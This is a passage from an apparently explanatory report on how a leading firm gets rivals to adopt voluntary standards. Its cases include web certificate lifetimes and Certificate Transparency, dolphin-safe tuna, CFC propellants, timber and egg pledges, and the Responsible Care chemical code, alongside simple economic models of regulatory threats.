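The 2025 ballot also limits how long an issuer can reuse a check that the applicant controls an address. The limit will be 10 days by 2029. A mistaken check could then do harm for at most 57 days, compared with 1,650 under the 2019 rules.

Several things had changed since the earlier defeats. The proposal was revised several times after comments from issuers and their customers, and its last step was four years away. Issuers had also learned that a browser maker might act alone if they refused. These influences are hard to separate because the vote took place after Apple's 2020 rule. The proposal's easy passage in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that persuasion works by itself.

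### Making issuers publish their certificates

Google's other rule deals with certificates that should never have been issued. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's addresses. Somebody used it to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. Google had no dealings with DigiNotar and no routine way of learning that the certificate existed.

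Google engineers responded with a system called Certificate Transparency. The issuer sends each new certificate to logs that anyone can read. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate, and the browser refuses certificates without the required timestamps. The log entries are linked mathematically, so an operator who deletes or alters one leaves evidence. A browser may still accept a false certificate, but the owner of the web address can find it by watching the logs.

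In 2015 the logs showed that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created a certificate for google.com during internal testing without Google's permission. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. After further lapses were found in 2017, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates in stages. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert that year, and Chrome completed the removal in October 2018. This showed the remaining issuers that Chrome could stop trusting even a very large one, which must have made Apple's warning in 2020 easier to believe.

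Chrome extended the logging requirement to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018, while Firefox did not enforce logging until February 2025. Firefox users still benefited from logging in the meantime, because issuers needed their certificates to work in Chrome and so logged nearly all of them. The owner of a web address could find a false certificate in the logs whichever browser its visitors used.

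Logging also made other rules easier to enforce. In the discussion after Apple's notice, Wayne Thayer, who had recently run Mozilla's programme for issuers, was fairly certain that Firefox had no code to reject overlong certificates. He still saw value in a written policy, because anyone could spot violations in the logs and the issuer would then have to file a public report. Google also uses the logs to enforce Chrome's lifetime rule. Issuers had sometimes backdated certificates to avoid a new rule, so Google applies the 398-day limit if either the certificate's own date or its first appearance in a log falls after the deadline.

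The logs can also make a punishment less disruptive. When Apple stopped trusting certificates from part of the Chinese issuer WoSign in 2016, it continued to accept those logged by a cut-off date. *Certificate is not standards compliant* (2024), a thread on Apple's user forum, quotes the notice. Existing customers had time to move to another issuer, and WoSign could not get around the cut-off by backdating new certificates.

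### Who pays, and who decides

Most of the opposition to shorter lifetimes concerned the burden on site operators. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, reported surveys by three issuers: DigiCert, GoDaddy and Bailey's own company, Entrust. Of the 3,850 organisations that replied, 82 percent opposed the 398-day limit, and at least 70 percent of DigiCert's and Entrust's respondents did not automate renewals. The issuers had a stake in the answer, and they surveyed only customers who chose to reply, not the website visitors whom a false certificate would harm. But the surveys are good evidence that many operators expected extra work.

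Google answered that many issuers had promised the additional certificates free of charge, but this does not account for the labour of installing them. If each renewal takes 20 minutes by hand, an organisation with 1,000 certificates would spend about 300 hours a year on renewals under the 398-day limit and nearly 2,600 under the 47-day limit. The latter is more than a full-time job, so the organisation will have to automate. Browser makers regard automation as a benefit in itself, since forgotten renewals already cause outages.

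Some equipment can't renew certificates automatically. Feisty Duck's *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty Seven Days* expects operators to put another server in front of such equipment, and some companies to run private issuers for their internal systems. It also warns that the public logs are having trouble handling the volume, and reports that three of them malfunctioned and shut down within a month. The Taiwanese issuer TWCA, which abstained in 2025, feared that some sites would give up encryption altogether. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* explains that browsers give only a subtle warning about an unencrypted site but a much more alarming one about an expired certificate, so a site whose operator can't keep up might look better to visitors without encryption. How many sites drop encryption should become clearer after the 100-day limit takes effect in 2027.

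Entrust also objected to how browser makers used their power. Before the July 2020 vote, Bailey (2020), in *Ballot SC31*, argued that browser makers should not impose a rule after losing a ballot on it and then ask members to reverse their votes, calling this "a very bad precedent for collective decision-making". When casting Entrust's no vote, Bailey (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, cited the Forum's bylaws, which set a goal of substantial consensus and forbid members from using their participation to impede other members' products.

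Sleevi (2020), in *Ballot SC31*, replied that the Forum had never had authority over what a browser accepts. Google used the Baseline Requirements because they made issuers easier to assess, and if they stopped doing so, the Forum would lose its value too. Sleevi added that Google could run a mailing list itself. This is a reasonable account of who is responsible to users, since a browser maker has to answer for the sites its software marks as secure. But Sleevi also concedes most of Bailey's point, because a browser maker with enough users can set its own rules however issuers argue or vote.

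A browser maker could use the same power to impose a bad rule, because certificate issuers would have had to comply even if shorter lifetimes had been pointless. The main check is that other browser makers can refuse to adopt the rule and hope to win users from a browser that breaks too many sites. That check is weaker on a phone whose owner can't avoid the rule by changing browser.

Commercial interests are harder to identify here than in DuPont's case. Apple does not sell certificates to websites, so it had no obvious substitute to promote. Let's Encrypt could support the 2017 ballot without losing anything. Issuers that charge for certificates risked losing customers, since a website operator who has to automate anyway may switch to a free certificate. Several of these issuers have found ways to profit instead. *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates* (Coclin, 2020) offered DigiCert customers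 multi-year service plans under the new limit, and Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* endorsed the change and promoted the company's renewal software. These opportunities to profit may help explain the lack of opposition in 2025.

### The absence of a government threat

Legislation played little visible part in either episode. The arguments attached to the 2019 and 2025 ballots concern security and running costs, with no mention of a pending law. The Dutch government took over the running of DigiNotar, whose certificates it used for its own websites, but the logging rule came from Google. The credible threat of a stricter rule that issuers faced in 2017 also came from a browser maker. A champion can therefore succeed without the prospect of regulation if it controls something its targets need.

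Governments have since taken more interest in browser makers' power. A 2024 European Union law requires browsers to recognise a class of website certificates from issuers that EU governments supervise. Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers had objected that an earlier draft would make it harder for browsers to reject issuers they considered unsafe.

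## Making a public pledge that rivals match: StarKist and dolphin-safe tuna

Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea, the other two big American tuna brands, matched StarKist's dolphin-safe pledge on the day StarKist made it. StarKist had no power over them comparable to Apple's over certificate issuers, who followed Apple's rule because they needed Safari to accept their certificates.

A large firm's pledge weakens its rivals' excuse that the standard is impractical, much as DuPont's five-year estimate did for CFC substitutes. It also gives reporters and campaigners reason to ask every silent firm whether it will do the same, and shoppers new to the issue may start to expect the same from all brands. In the two-firm market, these effects can lead a lone adopter to gain customers instead of losing them, so that its rival no longer profits from holding out.

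However, making a pledge costs much less than keeping it. If the rival announces the standard and then ignores it, it keeps its customers, saves the cost of 3 and still gains 2 from the champion's compliance, for a total of 2. If buyers find out and take away 2 in business, it ends up with 0. Honest compliance gives it 1, so a false pledge is more profitable if the chance of discovery is below half.

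### Johnson Wax and CFC propellants

In June 1975, while scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs harmed ozone, the American household-products company Johnson Wax, now called SC Johnson, announced that it had removed CFC propellants from its production lines. It ran full-page advertisements and planned a label saying its cans had no "fluorocarbons claimed to harm the ozone layer", which would make shoppers wonder about competitors' cans. According to SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, the head of another company yelled at Sam Johnson, Johnson Wax's chief executive, that he was going to ruin the industry.

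Other consumer-goods companies soon followed, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before the federal ban took effect, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The pledge was not the only cause, since Oregon had banned CFC aerosols and New York required a label on them.

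Johnson Wax lost some business by going first. It left the aerosol market in several countries and gave up a leading antiperspirant brand in Britain. But the replacement propellants, propane and isobutane, were so cheap that the company says it saved millions of dollars. Rivals could therefore follow at a profit, so the case is weak evidence that a pledge can spread an expensive standard.

### Why boats netted dolphins

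In the eastern tropical Pacific, a layer of oxygen-poor water keeps yellowfin tuna near the surface, where large ones swim with dolphins. Dolphins and the seabirds above them are easy to spot, so from the late 1950s fishing crews used them to find tuna. *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) describes how speedboats chase the dolphins towards the ship while it lays a net up to two kilometres long around the whole school. The crew then closes the bottom of the net, and dolphins tangled in the mesh drown.

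Fishermen had their own reason to reduce these deaths, because freeing dolphins took time. In 1959 a San Diego captain tried reversing the ship so that the far edge of the net sank and the dolphins escaped over it. Others later added a panel of finer mesh that was less likely to catch a flipper. Deaths fell from an estimated 550,000 in 1961 to about 20,000 in 1980.

American law also reduced dolphin deaths, but it applied mainly to American boats. After stricter rules in 1981, many owners registered their vessels abroad or fished elsewhere, and foreign fleets grew. In 1986 the fishery killed more than 100,000 dolphins. Congress responded in 1988 by requiring an observer on every American boat in the fishery and tightening the conditions on imported tuna.

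### The boycott and the labelling bills

In 1987 Sam LaBudde, an activist working with the American environmental group Earth Island Institute, took a job on a Panamanian tuna boat and secretly filmed dolphins dying in its nets. National television showed the film, and environmental groups called for a boycott of canned tuna. Campaigners focused on Heinz, the food company that owned StarKist. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *United States consumers boycott tuna to protect dolphins, 1988-1990* describes how campaigners petitioned on university campuses and people in the film and music industries lobbied Heinz's president, Tony O'Reilly.

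The boycott may not have cost the canners many sales. Americans were eating more tuna, but Reason's *Sorry, Charley* (1990) reports that the canners feared the boycott was slowing the increase.

They also faced a bill in Congress, sponsored by Senator Joseph Biden, that would have made them label every can containing tuna caught in nets that ensnare dolphins. According to The Holmes Report's *Dolphin Safe Fishermen Endangered* (1991), American boat owners ran a public relations campaign to change the bill, arguing that LaBudde's film showed an untrained foreign crew with the wrong equipment.

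### Three pledges in one day

StarKist announced on 12 April 1990 that it would stop buying tuna caught in association with dolphins. Danaher and Mark write that the news surprised its competitors. Bumble Bee and Van Camp, which sold Chicken of the Sea, followed within a few hours. Together the three canners had 84 percent of the American market, so once they had all agreed, there was little room for anyone else to sell tuna caught the old way.

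The canners could switch because they mostly bought fish instead of catching it, and tuna in the western Pacific does not swim with dolphins. Van Camp had only a few boats under contract in the eastern Pacific and asked them to move. O'Reilly expected StarKist's change to add "a couple or more cents" to the price of a can.

Bumble Bee, owned by the Thai company Unicord, matched StarKist's pledge within hours but had more trouble convincing people that it had changed. Eight months later, in December, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that environmental groups were satisfied with StarKist and Van Camp, but that Bumble Bee and Earth Island had recently attacked each other in full-page newspaper advertisements. Bumble Bee's executives said the company met the new standard.

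Boat owners fared worse than any canner. August Felando, who led the American Tunaboat Association, said in the Deseret News report that they had lost their market. Most American boats moved to the western Pacific, according to a case study from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. Foreign fleets often could not afford to fish so far from home, and they lost access to the US, which bought half the world's canned tuna. They sold some of their catch at low prices to canneries in Italy.

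### Who checked

President Bush signed the Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act on 28 November 1990. The act defined the term "dolphin safe" but left labeling voluntary, whereas Biden's original bill would have required canners to use a label. For tuna caught by large boats in the eastern tropical Pacific, a canner could use the term only if an observer confirmed that the boat had not netted dolphins at any point in the trip.

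This made false pledges in that region risky. Shoppers cannot tell how a fish was caught, but observers were already counting dead dolphins on American boats and on a growing share of foreign ones, largely at public expense. The checking was much weaker elsewhere, and elsewhere was where the canners had moved their buying. In 2021 all three brands were still facing claims that they misled shoppers, as reported by Ebersole (2021), in *How ‘dolphin safe’ is canned tuna, really?*

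### What buyers did

Because nearly every can carried the label, economists could not compare sales of labelled and unlabelled tuna. Teisl, Roe and Hicks (2002), in *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?*, instead used monthly sales from 3,000 supermarkets between April 1988 and December 1995 to estimate how spending shifted among tuna, luncheon meat, other canned seafood and canned red meat. Their model controlled for prices, advertising, seasons, news coverage and existing trends.

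Tuna's share of this spending fell by about 0.7 percentage points in the three months after the television broadcast. The label slowly restored about the same amount, or slightly more, over 18 months. Tuna's share was already falling for other reasons, but by December 1995 it was roughly one percentage point higher than it would have been without the label. The estimates imply that tuna made up only about 19 percent of the spending, so the gain is worth around 4 or 5 percent of tuna sales.

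Two earlier studies had found no significant effect, perhaps because they covered only 30 months after the label appeared. Teisl and colleagues also tested other starting dates, and April 1990 fit the data best. But they could not separate the effect of the printed label from that of the canners' announcements, which shoppers might have responded to even without the label.

They also estimated that the label was worth between half a cent and two cents a month to the average household, no more than the extra cost O'Reilly predicted for a single can. This is probably an underestimate, and it leaves out people who cared about dolphins but didn't buy tuna. But it suggests that the canners were protecting themselves against losing customers more than they were collecting a premium. Retail prices did not obviously rise afterwards.

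Because all three brands switched together, StarKist had little chance to take customers from its rivals. Canned tuna as a whole did gain measurably, at the expense of luncheon meat.

### Fewer deaths, but not fewer nets

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which manages tuna fishing in the region, publishes how many times boats net dolphins each year ("sets") and how many dolphins die. The figures below come from its *AIDCP Dolphin mortality table*, except the last column, which is calculated from them.

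| Year | Sets on dolphins | Dolphin deaths | Deaths per 100 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 12,827 | 98,451 | 768 |
| 1990 | 10,997 | 53,874 | 490 |
| 1991 | 9,661 | 27,127 | 281 |
| 1992 | 10,398 | 15,539 | 149 |
| 1993 | 6,953 | 3,601 | 52 |
| 2003 | 13,760 | 1,492 | 11 |
| 2024 | 10,554 | 859 | 8 |

The pledge was meant to stop boats from netting dolphins, and it largely did so among those that supplied American canners. Other boats continued but became much better at releasing the dolphins. In 2003, boats netted dolphins more often than in the year before the pledge but killed 98 percent fewer.

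Ballance and colleagues attribute most of the decline in dolphin deaths to better equipment and technique, and to a 1992 agreement among the fishing countries. The agreement gave each boat its own annual limit on dolphin deaths, and a boat that reached its limit had to stop netting dolphins. Before then, a careful captain gained little if others were careless. The steepest fall in the table, 77 percent, came in 1993, just after the agreement.

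The pledge still contributed, because the foreign fleets accepted these limits partly in the hope of returning to the American market. But the United States was also threatening and imposing import bans, and the USDA Economic Research Service concluded that nobody could say how much of the improvement was due to labelling.

It is also uncertain whether the dolphins have recovered. By 1993, one of the two most affected populations was at 44 percent of its original size and the other at 19 percent. The last survey was in 2006. Around 2000, boats were chasing the average dolphin in the worse-hit population about ten times a year, and these chases may separate mothers from their calves.

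*Dolphin-safe Tuna Label by Earth Island Institute* (Kwon, 2012), a student case study, reports that setting nets around dolphins to catch tuna brings in fewer unwanted fish than other methods do. The other methods catch more young tuna that have not yet bred, and critics say they also catch sharks and sea turtles. Earth Island disputed that a return to netting dolphins would reduce this waste. Kwon gives no figures for either side, but the canners' switch to smaller tuna makes the concern about young fish plausible. By the mid-1990s the environmental movement had split, and Greenpeace, which had backed the boycott, supported a weaker definition of "dolphin safe".

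### Mexico's complaint

The United States banned Mexican tuna in February 1991 because Mexican boats killed too many dolphins. Mexico complained under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). A panel found that the ban broke GATT rules but the labelling law did not, since the law treated foreign and American tuna alike and did not block imports.

In 1997 Congress agreed to let tuna caught by netting dolphins carry the dolphin-safe label if no dolphins died, provided that research found the chase did them no serious harm. The government announced in 2002 that the chase did no serious harm, but campaigners sued and the courts kept the old definition. A looser definition might not have helped Mexico much, because the big canners and several grocery and restaurant chains had promised to keep to the stricter one.

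Mexico went to the WTO in 2008 with a better argument, that American rules demanded much more proof for tuna from the eastern tropical Pacific than for tuna from anywhere else. The WTO agreed in 2012, ruled in 2015 that an American rule change had not fixed the problem, and in 2017 allowed Mexico to impose $163 million a year in trade sanctions. By then the United States had again tightened its checks on tuna from other oceans, and the WTO found these newer rules acceptable. USTR's *United States Secures Final Win in Tuna / Dolphin-Safe Labeling Dispute with Mexico* (2018) announced the final ruling in December 2018.

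### Timber and eggs

Home Depot, the largest American seller of timber, made a similar pledge in August 1999 after a two-year campaign by the Rainforest Action Network. It promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002. Its main rival, Lowe's, announced its own policy in 2000, and by that October the chains Menard's and 84 Lumber had joined them. BuildingGreen's *84 Lumber Commits to Certified Lumber Policy* (2000) noted that the policies varied in detail.

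Home Depot made real changes at first. According to a Reuters report republished by IATP (2003), its yearly purchases of wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council had grown from $20 million to over $200 million, and it had cut purchases of Indonesian lauan, a tropical timber often logged illegally, by 70 percent. These were the company's own figures, and certified wood was still a small part of the roughly $5 billion of wood products it sold each year. The campaigners who had targeted the company were impressed, but said it had not yet changed logging across the industry.

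NRDC's *Home Depot*, a 2022 article by an American environmental group, criticizes the company for still using the pledge's 1999 wording and never defining an "endangered" region. Without a definition, nobody outside the company could show that it had broken its promise. By then Lowe's, which had followed Home Depot, had set a target of using only certified or otherwise controlled wood by 2025.

Food companies have made many more pledges about eggs. Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) counts over 3,400 companies that have promised to use only cage-free eggs. It reports that the cage-free share of American hens rose from 10 to 46 percent, though Coefficient Giving funds farm animal campaigns and so has an interest in their success. Some companies did not keep their promises, and campaign groups have had to develop their own ways of tracking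 which ones did.

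## How the threat of regulation works

A regulatory threat is the prospect that government will impose a rule, perhaps a stricter one than the industry would set itself, if the industry does not act. StarKist and DuPont both faced one. When StarKist gave up tuna caught with dolphins, Congress was considering a bill to make canners label such tuna. When DuPont first backed limits on CFCs, one of its scientists and the director of its lobby group expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. Adopting a voluntary standard to prevent a law is called pre-emption.

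### Comparing a standard with the risk of a law

Suppose a voluntary standard would cost a firm *V* and a law would cost it *L*. If the firm does nothing, the law passes with probability *p*. (Here *p* is a probability, not the penalty in the two-firm model.) If adopting the standard would end the threat, the firm does better to adopt when

*V* < *p* × *L*

Suppose adopting the standard costs a firm *V* = 3, and a law would cost it *L* = 10 if it had done nothing. If the law has probability *p* = 0.4, doing nothing has an expected cost of 4, so the firm adopts the standard and saves 1 on average. At *p* = 0.2, the expected cost of doing nothing is 2, so the firm waits. The break-even probability is 0.3, so a law that probably won't pass can still lead the firm to adopt the standard.

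The threat also affects how strict the standard is. At *p* = 0.4 the firm would accept any standard that costs less than 4, and at *p* = 0.8 it would accept one that costs almost 8. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator that bargains with a firm, or with an industry's representative, over how far to cut pollution. Its companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), concludes that when there is only one firm, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, partly because a voluntary agreement can give the firm more flexibility than a law. The firm agrees to cut more pollution when the law is more likely.

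A voluntary standard that suits the firm can still be a bad deal for the public. Suppose a law would prevent harm worth 20, the standard would prevent harm worth 9, and the law would pass with probability *p*. Ignoring compliance costs, the law's expected benefit is 8 at *p* = 0.4, so a regulator should accept the standard. At *p* = 0.6 the expected benefit is 12, so the regulator should hold out for more, even though the firm would willingly agree to the standard.

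The simple condition assumes that adopting the standard ends the threat. If adoption only cuts the law's probability from 0.4 to 0.15, and the law would cost the firm a further 10, the firm spends 3 to save an average of 2.5. It should refuse, even though the threat is as strong as before, because the standard removes too little of it.

A firm may also find it cheaper to lobby against the law than to adopt the standard. If spending 0.5 on lobbyists cuts *p* from 0.4 to 0.2, the firm's total expected cost is 2.5, which is again less than the 3 it would pay for the standard. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) therefore treats the law's probability as something the two sides fight over, whereas simpler models take it as given.

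### Giving campaigners less reason to fight

In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model (*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, 2000), the threat of regulation comes from consumers. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a stricter rule. If they do, firms lobby against them, and the government's decision depends on how much pressure each side applies.

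Suppose a campaign would cost consumers 6 and win them a law worth 10. Firms can respond by offering a voluntary standard that is worth 5 to consumers:

| | Consumers stay out | Consumers campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No voluntary standard | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Standard worth 5 | 5 | 10.5 − 6 = 4.5 |

Consumers campaign unless firms adopt the standard, in which case they don't campaign and are better off than if they had. The last cell is 10.5 because, in the model, a voluntary cut reduces what the government later requires, but by less than the cut itself. Firms also gain, since they avoid a stricter rule and the expense of opposing it.

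Pre-emption works only if the cost of campaigning falls within a certain range. If it were 12, consumers would never campaign and firms would have no reason to act. If it were 1, consumers would gain 9 by campaigning, and firms would have to offer almost as much as the law, so they might prefer to fight. Maxwell and colleagues therefore doubt that governments should pay for consumers to take part in politics. They also favour letting competitors coordinate their voluntary standards, which widens the range.

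In the model, when firms cut pollution voluntarily, both they and consumers end up better off than they would have after a political fight, but only if lobbying by one side does little to change how effective the other side's lobbying is. Even then, pollution may end up further from the ideal level than it would have under the law. The model also assumes that firms can't reverse their voluntary cuts, for instance because they have built them into their factories. A published policy is much easier to withdraw, and the campaigners may have disbanded by the time a firm does so.

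Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states from 1987 to 1992. Releases fell by 40 percent, though no regulation required companies to cut them. They were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, after accounting for the possibility that pollution itself makes people join. This is good evidence that outside pressure matters, but weaker evidence that the threat of law does. Members of conservation groups can also embarrass a company or stop buying from it, and the federal government began making firms disclose their releases in 1987.

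### When one firm's refusal changes nothing

When a law threatens a whole industry, the problem of the two-firm market returns. Suppose each of ten firms would pay *V* = 3 to adopt the standard and *L* = 10 if the law passed. The law has a probability of *p* = 0.4, and each adoption cuts that by 0.04. If all ten adopt, each pays 3 and avoids an expected cost of 4. But a firm that adopts alone pays 3 to reduce its own expected cost by only 0.4, so no firm adopts and the probability of the law stays at 0.4.

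The threat of regulation adds only to *b*, the benefit that each adoption brings to every firm, including those that do nothing. Unlike an actual law, it does not penalise a firm for skipping the standard, so firms can free-ride. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely when there are many firms.

A regulator can reduce the problem by setting a clear target. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss that target. Cutting 2 units costs a firm $4, and cutting 4 units costs $16. The table shows each firm's profit, which would be $100 with no cuts and no tax.

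| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 joins** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **Firm 1 refuses** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If Firm 2 refuses, Firm 1 earns $84 by making the whole cut alone and $64 by letting the tax take effect. Firm 1 should therefore make the cut, even though Firm 2 then earns $16 more than it does. One firm meets the target for both, so a champion has a reason to go first even without a cost advantage or good publicity. The model can't predict which firm will make the cut.

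With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm acting alone would earn $36 whether it made the whole cut or paid the tax, so both firms might refuse. Dawson and Segerson show that when there are more firms, usually only some take part, but the target can still be met. This wastes money because one firm making a deep cut spends more than two firms sharing it.

These results depend on a definite target and a tax that is certain to follow if the target is missed, so that each participant knows dropping out would trigger the tax. A firm cannot know this from a politician's warning that its industry must do better or face consequences, unless the firm is so large that lawmakers would judge the whole industry by what it did.

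### Forestalling a law or steering it

A champion can respond to the threat of regulation by organising a voluntary standard that makes a law seem unnecessary. It can also use the threat of a harsh law to win its rivals' support for a milder one. If the harsh law would cost a rival 10 and has a 0.6 probability of passing, its expected cost is 6, so the rival should prefer a milder law that is certain to pass and costs 5.

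Steering lawmakers toward a milder law has a large advantage for the champion, because the law binds every firm and none can leave the work to others. DuPont did something like this with the Montreal Protocol, which it accepted partly because it feared a faster domestic law. But lawmakers can later go beyond the milder version, as DuPont found when the treaty's limits became a ban.

Rivals also have to believe in the threat, and a champion that wants their support has a reason to exaggerate it, so a bill with named sponsors and a scheduled vote is more convincing than the champion's own warnings.

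A different weakness of a voluntary standard is that its success removes the reason to follow it. Once lawmakers lose interest, *p* falls, and a firm that adopted the standard to avoid a law saves money by neglecting it. DuPont's research on CFC substitutes lapsed this way in the early 1980s. An industry code can also decay, but less visibly, because members may stay signed up after they stop trying to follow it.

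### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, which the chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal gas leak, is the best-studied voluntary safety code. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which covered plant safety, pollution, transport, emergencies and dealings with customers and neighbours. It contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members had to reduce waste continually, but each chose its own target. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

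Enforcement was just as loose, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each year a company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside check required. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so at the time of King and Lenox's study, and antitrust law limited the penalties competitors could impose on one another.

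Such a programme could still work, because executives might feel embarrassed in front of their peers and careful companies could teach careless ones. But a polluter might also join to improve its image and then do little, and a company that had been trying might relax once membership protected it from criticism. After an accident, membership could help a firm argue that it had followed accepted practice.

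### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these possibilities with federal data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Firms that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than expected.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members did not lead the improvement. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. Their data can't separate that effect from other changes around 1990, such as stricter federal rules on hazardous air pollutants.

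Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants. The gap was statistically significant in the simpler analysis, but not when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That method removes lasting differences between firms, but relies on the few firms that joined or left to estimate the effect of membership. The study is therefore strong evidence that membership brought no large improvement, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

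In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger identified two problems with King and Lenox's work. Firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways the data don't show. King and Lenox also estimated plant sizes partly from a figure that many plants reported incorrectly. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method relies on companies joining as a whole but polluting plant by plant. If local pressure in New Jersey pushes Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining costs Dow less, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. Pressure in New Jersey shouldn't otherwise affect the Louisiana plant, so the effect of membership can be measured there separately from Dow's reasons for joining. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its other plants, a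 possibility they tested for statistically.

An early draft, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that members did not reduce pollution relative to output, which it approximated by number of employees. In some of its analyses, members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of comparable plants. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership set plants back roughly four years. The estimate changed considerably between versions, so its exact size is not very reliable, but neither version found that joining reduced pollution on average.

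From 2002 Responsible Care required outside certification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox with helping the programme achieve its promise. Certification addresses the weakness both studies found, but their data end in 1996 and 2001, so they can't show whether certified members polluted less.

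### What makes firms keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when those that commit to self-regulation actually comply better. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

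The finding about explicit threats is compatible with the theory because the two concern different decisions. The condition *V* < *p* × *L* explains why a firm agrees to a standard. Whether it then keeps to the standard depends on the chance that someone notices if it doesn't. Suppose complying costs 3, while signing the code and doing a little paperwork costs 0.5. If lawmakers can't tell the difference, the firm saves 2.5 by pretending. An inspector with a 50 percent chance of catching it would need to impose a penalty above 5 to make compliance worthwhile.

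Firms that sign under direct threat may also be the ones that least wanted to sign. Regulators probably threaten the firms they trust least, so part of the difference may come from which firms are threatened rather than from the threats themselves. For a champion, this means that frightening a reluctant rival into signing does little good unless someone checks on that rival afterwards.

The American nuclear power industry had such a check. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. It twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, thought it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents and called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox similarly conclude that sanctions should come from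 outsiders who know enough to judge individual firms. Nuclear power was also an easier case than chemicals because it had fewer companies, which competed less.

Federal rules made Responsible Care unusually easy to study, because they required plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined the programme. Many industries publish no similar data, so a code that changed nothing could look successful for years, especially if members reported their own progress.

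### The threat in the historical cases

Of the champions, DuPont faced the strongest threat of regulation. StarKist faced a moderate threat, since the labelling bill would not have banned the fishing method. The boycott also gave the company a reason to act. Visa seems to have needed no threat, because it made its security programme compulsory eight years before the hearing where lawmakers raised the possibility of federal legislation.

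For web certificates, a browser maker rather than a government made the threat, but the issuers' 2017 compromise resembles a firm's support for a mild law to avoid a harsh one. Four successful cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a champion with no control over access depends heavily on lawmakers who seem ready to act.

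## Whether the standard favours the champion

A champion can bring its rivals under a standard and still gain little from it. DuPont got a binding treaty on CFCs, then lost part of the market for substitutes to cheaper products. Whether a standard favours its champion is really four questions:

- Whose design became the standard?
- Who bears the cost of complying?
- Did the champion's profits or market share rise?
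- Did the public gain as well?

A standard may use its champion's text, give the champion an advantage or prevent harm, and often it does only some of these. Visa got its own text adopted, for example, but gained no obvious advantage over Mastercard, which enforced the same rule. A standard can also prevent a great deal of harm while enriching its champion, or be useless even though it costs its champion money.

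Profit is the hardest of these to judge, because it has to be compared with what the firm would have earned without the standard. A firm might earn 100 a year and expect a boycott to cut this to 60. If it backs a standard that removes the threat but costs 20 a year to comply with, its profit falls to 80, which is 20 less than before but 20 more than it would have earned without the standard. De Beers may have been in roughly this position.

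### De Beers and the boycott that never came

From the 1930s De Beers bought up the world's surplus rough diamonds to control supply. In the 1990s some of the stones on the market came from Unita, a rebel army fighting Angola's government, which earned an estimated $3.7 billion from diamonds between 1992 and 1997. Global Witness, a small London campaign group, published a report on this trade in December 1998. Its researcher Alex Yearsley told Espelund (2002), in *Blood Out of a Stone*, that witnesses had bought stones from Unita that ended up at De Beers, though the witnesses were not on the company's payroll.

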